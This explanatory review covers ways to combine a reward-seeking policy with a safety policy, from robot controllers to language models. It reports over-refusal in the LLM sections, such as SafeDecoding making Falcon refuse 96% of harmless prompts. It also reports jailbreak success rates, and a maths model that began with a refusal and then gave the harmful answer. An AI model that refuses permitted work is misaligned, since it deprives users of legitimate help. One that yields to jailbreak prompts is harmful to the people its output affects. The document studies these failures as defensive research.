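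*VADAR* (2026), a robotics paper by Saxena, Goel and colleagues, keeps the separate values but uses only one policy. It divides a long task into subgoals, learns a value for each, and trains the policy to maximise a weighted sum of these values. Each value is calculated on the assumption that this policy will choose the next action, so the sum does not combine incompatible futures. A variant adds safety constraints. In simulation, the method solved long household tasks that the policy almost never completed before this training. Learning separate values helped even when the policy was trained only on the final one, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from better learning rather than better arbitration.

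### Choosing only among proposed actions

The designer can also leave the Q-values unchanged and let the arbiter consider only each policy's highest-valued action. When the agent is between the doors, π_R proposes A and π_C proposes B. Neither proposes waiting, so the agent leaves. The Pac-Man bandit of Noothigattu and colleagues benefits from this restriction. Its training signal has the same flaw as the sum, but the bandit can choose only between the two proposed actions.

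This works when each proposal finishes something or can't be undone, but it can fail when the policies can reverse each other's progress. Suppose the two doors are at opposite ends of a corridor ten squares long, and the agent is next to door A. Going through the door scores 10 + 0 = 10. Walking towards door B scores 8.1 + 3.9 = 12.0, because π_R's Q-value assumes the agent will come back to door A. One square further along, returning towards A scores 9 + 3.5 = 12.5 and continuing scores 7.3 + 4.3 = 11.6. The agent therefore walks back and forth between these two squares forever, even though it follows one policy's proposal at every step. Correct Q-values would fix this, as would making the arbiter commit to one policy for longer.

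The restriction also excludes compromises such as the middle action in the three-action example, which neither policy ranks first. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found this flaw in a voting scheme for agents that weigh several moral theories. Each theory has a limited budget of votes and is trained to allocate them so as to maximise its own total. A theory that only slightly prefers one action may put its whole budget on it, so only an action that some theory ranks first can win.

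How much an agent loses by never compromising between policies depends on the task. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an arbiter that selects only among the behaviours of existing policies. It reports larger gains than choosing the best policy for each episode could produce. However, those policies shared one goal, and compromises help more when goals conflict.

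### Comparing values on different scales

Adding the two policies' Q-values makes sense only if both are measured in the same unit, as they are under the residual-penalty method. Policies built by different designers usually don't share a unit.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, proved that no arbiter can fully solve this problem. They treat the policies as voters and apply a version of Arrow's theorem, a famous result about elections. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list five properties that no arbiter can combine when there are three or more actions:

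- It works for any set of policies.
- If every policy prefers action A, the agent takes action A.
- The choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one policy's Q-values by a constant changes nothing.
- No policy always gets its way.

Neither the sum of Q-values nor the rules based on softmax have the fourth property. If π_C prefers one of two actions by 1 point, softmax gives that action a probability of 73%. If its designer had counted in tenths of a point, the difference would be 10 and the probability 99.995%. A weighted average limits the effect of a badly chosen scale because π_C contributes at most λ to any action's probability, the same cap that prevents a veto. A product has no such cap, so a large enough scale gives one policy complete control.

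Simpkins and Isbell demonstrated the effect in a grid world where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf. A separate module learned each task with Sarsa, and the arbiter added their Q-values. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the rabbit's final score fell. Their alternative, Arbi-Q, uses a third reward to learn which module to follow in each state. This reward is 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Arbi-Q scored about as well as adding the Q-values did when the modules' scales matched, and rescaling a module made no difference. The comparison favours Arbi-Q slightly, because the reward it learned from was also the score. More importantly, the designer still has to weigh food against meeting the wolf, but does so explicitly when writing the third reward.

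Following the more confident policy doesn't solve the problem. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tested this rule on Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a jointed pendulum and loses a point per step for up to 500 steps. Following the most confident of several policies gave an average return of −443, close to the worst possible return of −500. A policy's confidence depends on its training and the scale of its rewards, so high confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is right.

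Ecoffet and Lehman instead rescale each policy's Q-values by how much they typically vary. For each state they take the variance of the Q-values across actions, then average it over the states the agent visits and call the square root σ. With μ(s) as the mean Q-value in state s, the arbiter picks the action that maximises

(1 − λ)(Q_R(s, a) − μ_R(s))/σ_R + λ(Q_C(s, a) − μ_C(s))/σ_C.

Multiplying all of a policy's rewards by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so the choice stays the same. The rule instead violates the third property, because adding an action can change μ and σ. Ecoffet and Lehman also learn the Q-values from the actions the agent takes, which avoids the attractors.

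Rescaling gives the constraint more relative weight when it matters in only a few states, which a safety designer may welcome. Suppose there are two actions, and π_R prefers one of them by 10 points in every state, while π_C prefers one by 10 points in 1% of states and is indifferent elsewhere. Then σ_R is 5 and σ_C is 0.5, so at equal weights the constraint counts ten times as much as the reward in that 1% of states. But σ depends on which states the agent visits. If the agent learns to avoid the dangerous ones, σ_C shrinks and the constraint gains still more weight, even though λ is unchanged.

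## Blending and correcting actions in continuous control

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles or motor forces, an arbiter can average the two policies' actions, or let one policy adjust the action the other proposes, instead of choosing from a list. Both approaches can avoid the abrupt handovers of a switching arbiter, but the average of two safe actions can be unsafe.

### When the average hits the obstacle

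Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle in the middle of the road. π_R steers 20° to the left and π_C steers 20° to the right. Either action avoids the obstacle, but averaging them gives a steering angle of 0°, which takes the car into it.

The hazard of blending actions is well known in shared control, where a person and a program steer the same machine. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) points out that two safe trajectories can average into an unsafe one. Trautman also shows that linear blending assumes the person and the program each have a single best plan, which is wrong when there are two good ways around an obstacle. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a search for goal and obstacle positions that make blending fail. The search found collisions even with a nearly optimal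 human operator, because the human and the robot sometimes aimed for opposite sides of the obstacle.

The average of two safe actions is also safe if the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that every action between two safe ones is safe. Speeds below a limit form such a set, but steering angles that avoid a central obstacle don't, because they fall into two ranges with unsafe angles between them.

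π_R's action is often unsafe, and the average has to correct it. This works if the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions. If π_R's action has a margin of −2 and π_C's has a margin of +6, the blended action has a margin of −2(1 − b) + 6b, so any blending weight b of at least 0.25 is enough. This calculation would be wrong in the obstacle example, where the margin is positive for both actions but negative midway between them.

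A weight that depends on the state does not fully solve the problem unless it can jump from one value to another. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy's actions change continuously with the state, and it passes the obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, it must hit the obstacle from some position in between. This result also applies to a blend of two continuous policies with a continuous weight, because the blend is itself continuous.

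The dangerous starting positions can be very rare. In a simulation by Zou and colleagues, they covered less than a centimetre of the road, so tests from random positions would seldom find them. A real wheeled robot with a continuous policy collided when it started from the centre. Zou and colleagues solve this with a policy that outputs several candidate actions and takes the most probable one, which lets it jump from left to right. A switching arbiter can jump in the same way.

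Blending can also bring an agent to a standstill. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the two commands can cancel out and create unintended resting points. For example, if π_R drives a robot forward at 1 m/s and π_C drives it back at 1 m/s, the blended velocity is 1 − 2b m/s. The robot stops where b reaches 0.5, whereas a switching arbiter would send it back and forth. Jäger and colleagues add that blended controllers are hard to certify, and use switching in their own design.

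Another option is to correct the action after blending. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm. Its solver follows the blended command as closely as it can while keeping a safety margin around obstacles. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study with ten people, the solver reduced the time the arm spent violating safety constraints without making it worse at its task. However, the solver enforces the margin only approximately.

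A final check also can't always get the agent moving again. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. The blended controller is dangerous without a guard that ignores unsafe commands, but with one it stays where it is because the program can't find a safe enough route.

### How AutoSafe sets the blending weight

In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues present AutoSafe, which executes the weighted average b·a_C + (1 − b)·a_R of a safe controller's action and a learned reward policy's action. The weight depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

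b = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

The sharpness p determines how late the weight b rises. At a margin of 0.5, b is about 0.38 with p = 1 but only 0.08 with p = 5. At a margin of 0.1, b is about 0.85 and 0.60 respectively. A neural network, trained to increase reward, sets p between 1 and 25 for each state. The agent can therefore learn to delay intervention, but b is 1 at the boundary for every value of p.

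Blending also reduces exploration near danger. The reward policy explores by adding random noise to its actions, and blending multiplies the variance of this noise by (1 − b)². At half margin with p = 1, this leaves about 39% of the variance.

The formula for b imitates an ideal weight that Cao and colleagues derive by assuming that the margin changes in a straight line between the two actions. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the margin under π_R's noisy actions, and let m_C be the margin of the safe action. The smallest sufficient weight is then

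b = (βσ − μ) / (m_C − μ + βσ),

or zero if this is negative. The number β sets the level of caution, and a 5% risk corresponds to β ≈ 1.645 for normally distributed margins. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and m_C = 6, the weight is about 0.28. AutoSafe doesn't calculate this weight because σ is hard to estimate reliably during training. Its exponential curve keeps the main property, which is that the weight rises as the margin shrinks.

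If the monitor detects an imminent violation, AutoSafe sets b to 1 and executes the safe action alone. The safety guarantee comes from this hard override, as in the Simplex architecture. The blend affects only the actions taken before the override.

The guarantee also depends on deriving the safe policy from a known model instead of training it. The researchers approximate the system's motion with linear equations, then solve an optimisation problem for two matrices, F and P. F gives the safe action, a_C = Fs. P defines an ellipsoid of states, sᵀPs ≤ 1, which the modelled system never leaves under this controller, and the margin is based on 1 − sᵀPs. A policy learned from demonstrations or recorded violations has no such certificate, so using one in AutoSafe would keep the smooth blending but lose the guarantee.

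This design also largely avoids the central obstacle problem. In a linear model, the actions that keep the next state inside an ellipsoid form a convex set. Cao and colleagues ran an extra test with an obstacle in a quadrotor's way. They described the obstacle with flat boundaries and required the quadrotor to stay on the permitted side of each one, which always gives a convex region. They updated the boundaries as the quadrotor moved, and it reached its goal without a collision in the flights they show.

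### Why abrupt overrides slow learning

Many algorithms for continuous actions train a policy with a critic, a network that estimates Q-values. Training shifts the policy's action in the direction that the critic estimates would increase the expected return. With blending, a small change in π_R's action changes the executed action by 1 − b times as much, so at b = 0.38, π_R receives 62% of the usual training signal. With a hard override, the signal is zero because the executed action doesn't depend on π_R's proposal.

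A designer can instead treat the override as part of the environment, as Recovery RL's relabelling does. But the critic then can't learn which blocked proposals were closer to acceptable, because they all lead to the same executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". For example, if a filter reduces every steering angle above 10° to 10°, proposals of 12° and 45° earn the same reward. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which makes 12° better than 45°.

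Cao and colleagues tested how overrides affect a cart that balances a pole. The safe controller always steered the cart towards position 0, while the reward policy had to balance the pole at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m. The safe controller intervened against the task more often as the two goals moved further apart.

With hard switching and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 m, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. The critic's error rose sharply at about the same time, and the policy stopped improving. With AutoSafe, the blending weight kept falling, and performance was better at every target. The learned sharpness increased as the goals moved apart, so the agent relied less on a safe controller that was pulling it away from its target.

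The test shows that hard switching can stall learning, but not exactly why. AutoSafe reduces two possible causes, the missing signal and the sudden change in the system's behaviour at the switching point, which is hard for a neural network to approximate.

Overrides don't necessarily lower the performance that an agent can eventually reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an ideal filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. Such a filter leaves every safe action available, so the best policy with it is as good as the best safe policy. In tests on a standard safety benchmark, filtered agents had no violations during training and finished at least as well as unfiltered agents.

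This is compatible with the cart-pole result. The ellipsoid in that test covers only states that one linear controller can handle, so the filter was stricter than the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm converges, but algorithms that train neural networks often don't.

### Results on four tasks

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks: balancing the pole, regulating blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a point, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The hard-switching agent used the same safe controller as AutoSafe. The adaptive-weight agent learned a blending weight that maximised reward. The residual agent learned a correction and added it to the safe action. Each cell in the table gives the return and then the number of violations, averaged over five runs.

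| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe | 477.7, 0 | −131.2, 0 | 740.8, 0 | 2,015.2, 0 |
| Hard switching | 384.5, 0 | −124.0, 0 | 17.5, 50.0 | 1,880.5, 0.2 |
| Adaptive weight | 473.7, 39.8 | −384.1, 0 | 88.8, 47,149.6 | 477.4, 960.6 |
| Residual | 477.6, 16.4 | −503.3, 47.8 | 0.4, 1,258.8 | 1,493.5, 522.6 |
| Reward policy alone | 478.6, 74.4 | −155.0, 24.4 | 0.6, 2,437.2 | 601.5, 1,895.6 |

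The quadrotor results are the strongest evidence for blending. Both methods give the safe controller full control when the margin reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 for the quadrotor figures in the table. AutoSafe was also far ahead at thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, but at 0 it averaged one violation per run, so the override did not prevent every violation in practice.

On the four-legged robot, the threshold matters more than the method. The table again uses 0.5, where AutoSafe returned 2,015.2 but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 758. At 0.75, hard switching had no violations and returned 1,969.6, almost as high as AutoSafe's result in the table, while AutoSafe returned only 1,479.2. On the cart-pole, a higher threshold also improved hard switching's result, from 384.5 to 430.5, but it remained behind AutoSafe.

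On the glucose task, hard switching scored better than smooth blending at every threshold. The safe controller alone already scored between −130 and −142, so neither method could gain much by learning. On the quadrotor, the safe controller alone returned only about 10. Smooth blending therefore seems most useful when the task is hard to learn and the safe controller performs poorly.

Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole, with a small onboard computer choosing actions 50 times a second. In three runs, the agent learned safely and relied less on the safe controller over time.

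### Why tuning the weight for reward removes the protection

The adaptive-weight agent is based on *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024). The paper's agent blends a learned policy with a planner that uses an estimated model of the environment to avoid unsafe states. The weight on the planner starts close to 1 in every state, and training then adjusts it separately for each state to maximise the expected return of the blended action.

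Tian and colleagues report that their agent had no failures in the first 100 training episodes on any of four tasks, while an ordinary reward policy failed in between 19 and 99 of them. When they made the planner's model of a patient increasingly inaccurate, the agent failed only when the errors were large. They also prove that once the learned policy is optimal, the best weight on the planner is zero, so the planner does not permanently limit the agent's performance.

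That last result is also the method's weakness. If the policy that earns the most reward violates the constraint, training still drives the weight towards zero. The objective does not require the safe controller to take over near danger. Cao and colleagues found that violations increased dramatically as the weight fell, and that the agent learned little from the resulting data.

The rewards in the two sets of experiments probably explain much of the disagreement. On the glucose task, the reward falls to −1,000 when the patient's glucose leaves the permitted range, so a weight that maximises reward also has to keep the patient safe. Neither team found any violations on this task. The quadrotor's reward depends only on its distance from the target and the size of its actions. It includes no penalty for leaving the permitted space, and violations on the quadrotor task averaged about 47,000.

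The cart-pole result is less clear. Five runs would give exactly this average of 39.8 violations and standard deviation of 89.0 if one run had 199 violations and the others had none, so the method may be safe in most runs on that task and fail badly in a few.

Residual learning has a similar problem because nothing forces the correction to shrink near the boundary, so a large correction can cancel the safe action completely. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, a residual agent that started from the same planner failed in about 4 to 8 of the first 100 episodes.

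### A second policy that edits the first

A designer without a model can train the correction itself. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, train a reward policy that proposes an action a_R and a second policy, the safety editor, that sees both the state and the proposal. The editor outputs an adjustment Δa, and the agent executes

a = a_R + 2Δa,

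cut off at the limits of the action range. The factor of 2 lets the editor replace any proposal with any other action. Most proposals are safe, so the editor can usually output something close to zero.

The reward policy learns to maximise Q_R(s, a), the expected reward of the edited action. The editor learns to maximise

−max(0, Q_R(s, a_R) − Q_R(s, a)) − w·Q_cost(s, a).

The first term is the reward lost by editing, and it is zero if the edit increases the expected reward. Q_cost is the expected future cost of violations. The Lagrangian method sets the penalty weight w.

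Suppose a proposal is worth 10 points and has an expected cost of 0.5. A small edit would reduce these to 9 points and 0.1, and a large edit to 6 points and 0.02. With w = 10, the unedited proposal scores −5, the small edit −2 and the large edit −4.2, so the editor learns to make the small edit. With w = 100, the scores are −50, −11 and −6, so the editor learns to make the large edit.

The editor can adjust π_R's proposal instead of averaging two independent plans. If π_R steers 5° to the left of an obstacle, the editor can add another 15° in the same direction. The reward policy also keeps a learning signal because its proposal still influences the executed action. But Zou and colleagues' theorem implies that an editor whose output changes smoothly can still fail when the car starts from the exact centre.

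Yu and colleagues tested the editor on 12 robot navigation tasks and two car-racing tasks, with nine runs each and a target of one violation per 2,000 steps. They scored each method by its task performance relative to an unconstrained agent, and reduced the score in proportion if violations exceeded the target. The editor averaged 1.10. A single policy trained with the Lagrangian method, using a network twice the usual size, averaged 0.67, and the unconstrained agent averaged 0.03. On some tasks, the editor had up to 200 times fewer violations than the unconstrained agent and a similar success rate.

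The editor's advantage was less consistent than the average suggests. It scored clearly higher than the other methods on seven of the 12 navigation tasks and about the same on the other five. Some of its scores are above 1 because the unconstrained agent was surprisingly poor at the task. On the racing task with obstacles, the editor scored only 0.57, but this was still well ahead of the alternatives.

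Two variants show which parts of the design matter. An editor that replaced the proposed action instead of adding to it performed worse on the navigation tasks. Another variant minimised the distance between the proposed and edited actions instead of the lost reward. This made little difference in navigation but greatly reduced the return in racing, where two almost equal steering angles can have very different consequences. On the track with obstacles, the agent barely improved.

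The editor has to learn from violations, so it is unsuitable if failures during training are unacceptable. On the four tasks used by Tian and colleagues, it failed in about 7, 75, 97 and 17 of the first 100 training episodes. Training it first in a simulator reduced the failures, but eliminated them only on the glucose task. Yu and colleagues aimed for a low violation rate by the end of training, so these results don't contradict theirs.

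Markgraf and colleagues later compared two ways to train a reward policy with a filter that calculates the correction instead of learning it. The filter can be treated as part of the environment, or as part of the policy, so that training signals pass through the correction, as they do with the editor. Action aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, because part of the training signal disappears completely. With a suitable penalty on corrections, however, this approach could match or outperform the other. Their filter selects the safe action closest to the proposal and assumes that the safe actions form a convex set. That assumption fails when an obstacle is straight ahead, because a proposal to drive straight on can have two equally close safe alternatives, one on each side.

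## Two policies in one language model

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. If a developer tunes one copy of a model to be helpful and another to refuse harmful requests, an arbiter has to combine them, as in a robot with two controllers. Many of these arbiters act only on the first few tokens, because an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

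### A router between a willing and an unwilling model

*MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains two extreme variants of the same base model. The willing variant learns to comply with 300 malicious instructions, and the unwilling variant learns to refuse 300 harmless ones. The unwilling variant resembles a recovery policy because it does no useful work. The willing variant is less safe than the base model. Neither is fit to run alone, so the system's safety and usefulness depend on the router that combines them.

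Each variant adds a small correction to one matrix in every layer of the base model. In each layer, the router takes the vector h that represents the text so far and calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each variant:

w = sigmoid((hUV + b₁)W + b₂).

The matrices U, V and W and the constants b₁ and b₂ are learned separately for the two variants. The layer then outputs

o = w_willing × o_willing + w_unwilling × o_unwilling.

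The router therefore blends the two variants inside the network instead of choosing between finished answers. It learns from harmless instructions paired with helpful answers and malicious instructions paired with refusals. Another training term pushes the weight on the appropriate variant towards 1 and the weight on the other towards 0. Removing this term raised the share of harmful prompts that succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model from 2.4% to 33.4%. To save time, the router acts only on the first five tokens, and the base model writes the rest.

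The router cut the success rate of prompts designed to get round Vicuna's safety training from 46.6% to 3.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single model on the same data reduced it only to 35.4%. Helpfulness, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5, fell from 3.89 to 3.68. The router helped another model, Falcon, much less on a set of plainly malicious requests. Falcon complied with 23.5% of them without the router, 17.5% with it, and only 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

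*MoGU V2* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) puts routers only in the second half of the layers, where a simple classifier best separated malicious instructions from harmless ones. It also lets part of the base model adapt while the routers train. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, these changes reduced the added parameters from 273 million to 141 million. The table compares both versions of MoGU with SafeDecoding, which gives a safety-tuned model a fixed influence over the first tokens. The first results column averages seven sets of harmful prompts, and the last counts common refusal phrases in answers to 800 harmless prompts.

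| Model | Method | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Helpfulness | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 38.3% | 4.23 | 5.8% |
| Vicuna | SafeDecoding | 12.6% | 2.56 | 41.3% |
| Vicuna | MoGU | 2.4% | 3.97 | 22.9% |
| Vicuna | MoGU V2 | 2.8% | 4.19 | 6.8% |
| Falcon | None | 61.8% | 3.33 | 4.5% |
| Falcon | SafeDecoding | 0.8% | 1.70 | 96.1% |
| Falcon | MoGU | 10.7% | 3.32 | 5.5% |
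| Falcon | MoGU V2 | 6.6% | 3.27 | 3.0% |

SafeDecoding made Falcon safe mainly by making it refuse almost everything. A router can avoid this because its mixing weights depend on the request, just as an arbiter that chooses between policies based on the state can do better than one that chooses at random.

Vicuna with the first MoGU refused 2.05% of harmless prompts in the 2024 paper but 22.9% in the 2025 paper. A longer list of refusal phrases can't explain most of the gap, since the figure for unmodified Vicuna rose only from 3.6% to 5.8%. The first router may give different results each time it is trained. It also did badly on the newer Qwen2, raising refusals of harmless prompts from 6.1% to 31.0%. The second version reduced this to 10.5%, and it lowered the harmfulness scores of two small reasoning models by an average of 1.77 points on a five-point scale. All these models have about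 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models in wide use.

### When a product of two models is optimal

Developers usually tune a model to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from the base model π₀. For a complete answer y, the tuned policy π maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. To find the best policy, define

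q(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β·KL(π‖q).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals q, so the best policy is q. Ideal tuning therefore multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r(y)/β).

Now suppose that π_R is optimal for the reward r_R and π_C for the reward r_C, with the same base model and the same β. Their weighted product is

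π_R(y)^(1 − λ) × π_C(y)^λ ∝ π₀(y)·exp([(1 − λ)r_R(y) + λr_C(y)]/β).

The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the two rewards, so the developer can change λ without retraining. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to other penalties for diverging from the base model. The sum of Q-values failed in the two-door example because each Q-value was calculated as if its own policy would make all later decisions. That problem doesn't arise here, because there are no decisions left to make after a complete answer.

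The result holds only if the developer trained both models with the same β. If π_C was trained with a β twice as large as the other model's, r_C has only half the weight set by λ in the product.

An optimal policy in this sense can still be unsafe. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out that such a policy inherits the base model's biases and can make a lower-reward answer more likely than a higher-reward one. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times the probability of a safe one, the safe answer's combined reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The difference in reward multiplies the safe answer's relative probability by e⁵ ≈ 148, so the harmful answer is still almost seven times as likely.

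### Why multiplying token by token is only an approximation

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so no program can calculate the product for all of them. Instead, the arbiter multiplies the two models' probabilities for each possible next token, rescales the products to sum to one, picks a token and repeats.

This gives the wrong probabilities for the early tokens. In the whole-answer product, the weight of a first token a is

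π_R(a)^(1 − λ) × π_C(a)^λ × S(a),

where S(a) is the sum of π_R(c|a)^(1 − λ) × π_C(c|a)^λ over all continuations c. If the models would continue in the same way after a, S(a) is 1. The more their continuations differ, the closer it gets to zero. The token-by-token method leaves out S(a), so it is too ready to choose openings after which the models disagree. Each model's probability for an opening reflects how that model would continue, which brings back the assumption of continued control.

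For example, suppose both models give opening A a probability of 60% and opening B 40%. After B, they continue identically. After A, π_R gives dangerous instructions 99% of the time and a warning 1% of the time, while π_C does the reverse. With λ = 0.5, S(A) is 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.2. The whole-answer product therefore picks A about 23% of the time and gives the instructions in 11.5% of answers. The token-by-token method picks A 60% of the time and gives the instructions in 30% of answers.

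The approximation often works well on average. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use it to combine a tuned model with its base model, which has the same effect as changing β. The result behaved much like a model retrained with the new β. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tuned small models on separate rewards and tried to predict the result of training on a combination of them. The product recovered most of the reward gained by training, and its errors were often similar to the difference between two training runs. However, average reward is a poor guide to the rare harmful answers that the constraint policy is meant to prevent.

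As one remedy, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses the rewards of complete answers to train a model that predicts the value of partial ones. Some earlier methods applied a reward model for complete answers directly to partial ones, which gave noisy signals.

### What mixing costs in practice

Shi and colleagues tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on people's preferences for better answers and another on preferences for safer ones. The token-by-token product of the two models generally gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than averaging their parameters. A model retrained for each trade-off did slightly better than the product.

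They also combined a coding model, a model tuned for safety and a model tuned for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 respectively, the combination solved 45.1% of a set of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. The rate of toxic outputs fell from 5% to 0.58%. Equal weights almost eliminated toxic outputs, but the combination then solved only 22.0% of the problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. The models differed in size and training, so the optimality result did not apply, and the developer had to find good weights by testing.

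Even when the result applies, a product weakens each model's influence. If a refusal is 100 times as likely under π_C as under the base model, and π_R leaves its probability unchanged, a product with λ = 0.5 makes it only 10 times as likely. Hamidieh and colleagues sometimes scale up the combined change to compensate.

Running two models for every token also takes more time and memory, and Liu and colleagues report that their method doubles both. Mixing only the opening of an answer reduces the extra computation. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) does this to improve the safety of specialist models, such as medical and financial models that lost much of their caution in specialist training. It averages the specialist's next-token probabilities with those of a small safety-tuned model, weighting the two equally, usually for six tokens. It keeps three candidate openings, the specialist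 completes each one, and a judge model picks the safest answer.

Across five models, the average refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5%, but on a set of more elaborate harmful prompts it rose by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%. A maths model needed 20 mixed tokens instead of six. With six, it began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer, because the arbiter returned control too early.

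When the two models' probabilities are averaged, neither model can rule out a token on its own, but after the first token this method always picks the most probable one. If the safety model puts 99% of its probability on one refusal word, the method will therefore pick that word unless the specialist puts as much on another. This probably explains why raising the safety model's weight above 0.5 brought little further gain.

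The drawbacks for users were larger than the headline result suggests. For one general model, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on one test and from 11.0% to 22.3% on another. Chawla and colleagues report that accuracy on a maths test and a medical test fell by only 0.4 points. But they measured accuracy with one candidate answer and no judge, whereas the main safety results used three candidates and a judge. The medical model also answered only 13.1% of questions correctly before the change, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Generating an answer took about twice as long as normal with one candidate and five times as long with three.

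Speed measurements can mislead when a method changes how often a model refuses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that SafeDecoding appeared to speed up a Llama model on one set of prompts. With SafeDecoding, the model refused about 63% of the prompts that it would normally answer, and refusals are short.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that models with a fixed adjustment towards refusal refused too many harmless requests and still complied with harmful ones. Deciding for each request whether to strengthen or weaken the tendency to refuse worked better, which supports using a router.

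### Averaging the models' weights

A developer can avoid running two models by averaging their parameters, also called weights:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_R + λθ_C.

Averaging the two models' parameters produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. If the models differ only in their final linear layer, this is equivalent to multiplying their next-token probabilities, but the equivalence doesn't hold in general. Shi and colleagues prove that the best policy for the combined reward may not lie between the two sets of parameters.

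Averaging the weights of two models that behave identically can produce a model that doesn't work. For example, one part of an attention layer depends only on the product of two matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But if a developer averages the original model equally with the reversed copy, both matrices become zero.

Models tuned from the same base are usually similar enough that averaging their parameters gives a usable model, but averaging tends to perform worse than combining their outputs. When helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally, Shi and colleagues' product of output distributions earned 12.8% more reward than the averaged model. Liu and colleagues also found that averaging performed worse.

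Averaging did not clearly beat ordinary training either. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025), plain weight averaging improved three groups of scores by an average of 7.4%, while training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data improved them by 9.7%. The paper also finds that the success of more elaborate merging methods depends on how they resolve conflicts between the models' changes. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models of different sizes. Whether merging works depends on the models, the merging ratio and the task, and the merged model may inherit unsafe behaviour from either source. Developers therefore have to test the safety of each merged model, even if they have tested both originals.

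### Ethical classifiers in text games

In a text game, a learned classifier can replace the constraint policy. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested this on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with scenes labelled for behaviour such as killing, deception and power-seeking. They first trained an agent on each game's score alone, then fine-tuned a small language model for each kind of behaviour to predict whether an action involves it. The classifiers' average accuracy was about 89%.

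When the agent plays, the arbiter uses the weighted average of probabilities that Glazier and colleagues tested on grids, with λ as the classifier's weight. The classifier gives higher probabilities to actions it rates as less likely to involve the unwanted behaviour. The table compares this agent with one from earlier work that was trained throughout with an "artificial conscience", a penalty on actions that a classifier labelled harmful. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns show violations as a percentage of those committed by an agent that acts at random.

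| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Classifier at λ = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifier at λ = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

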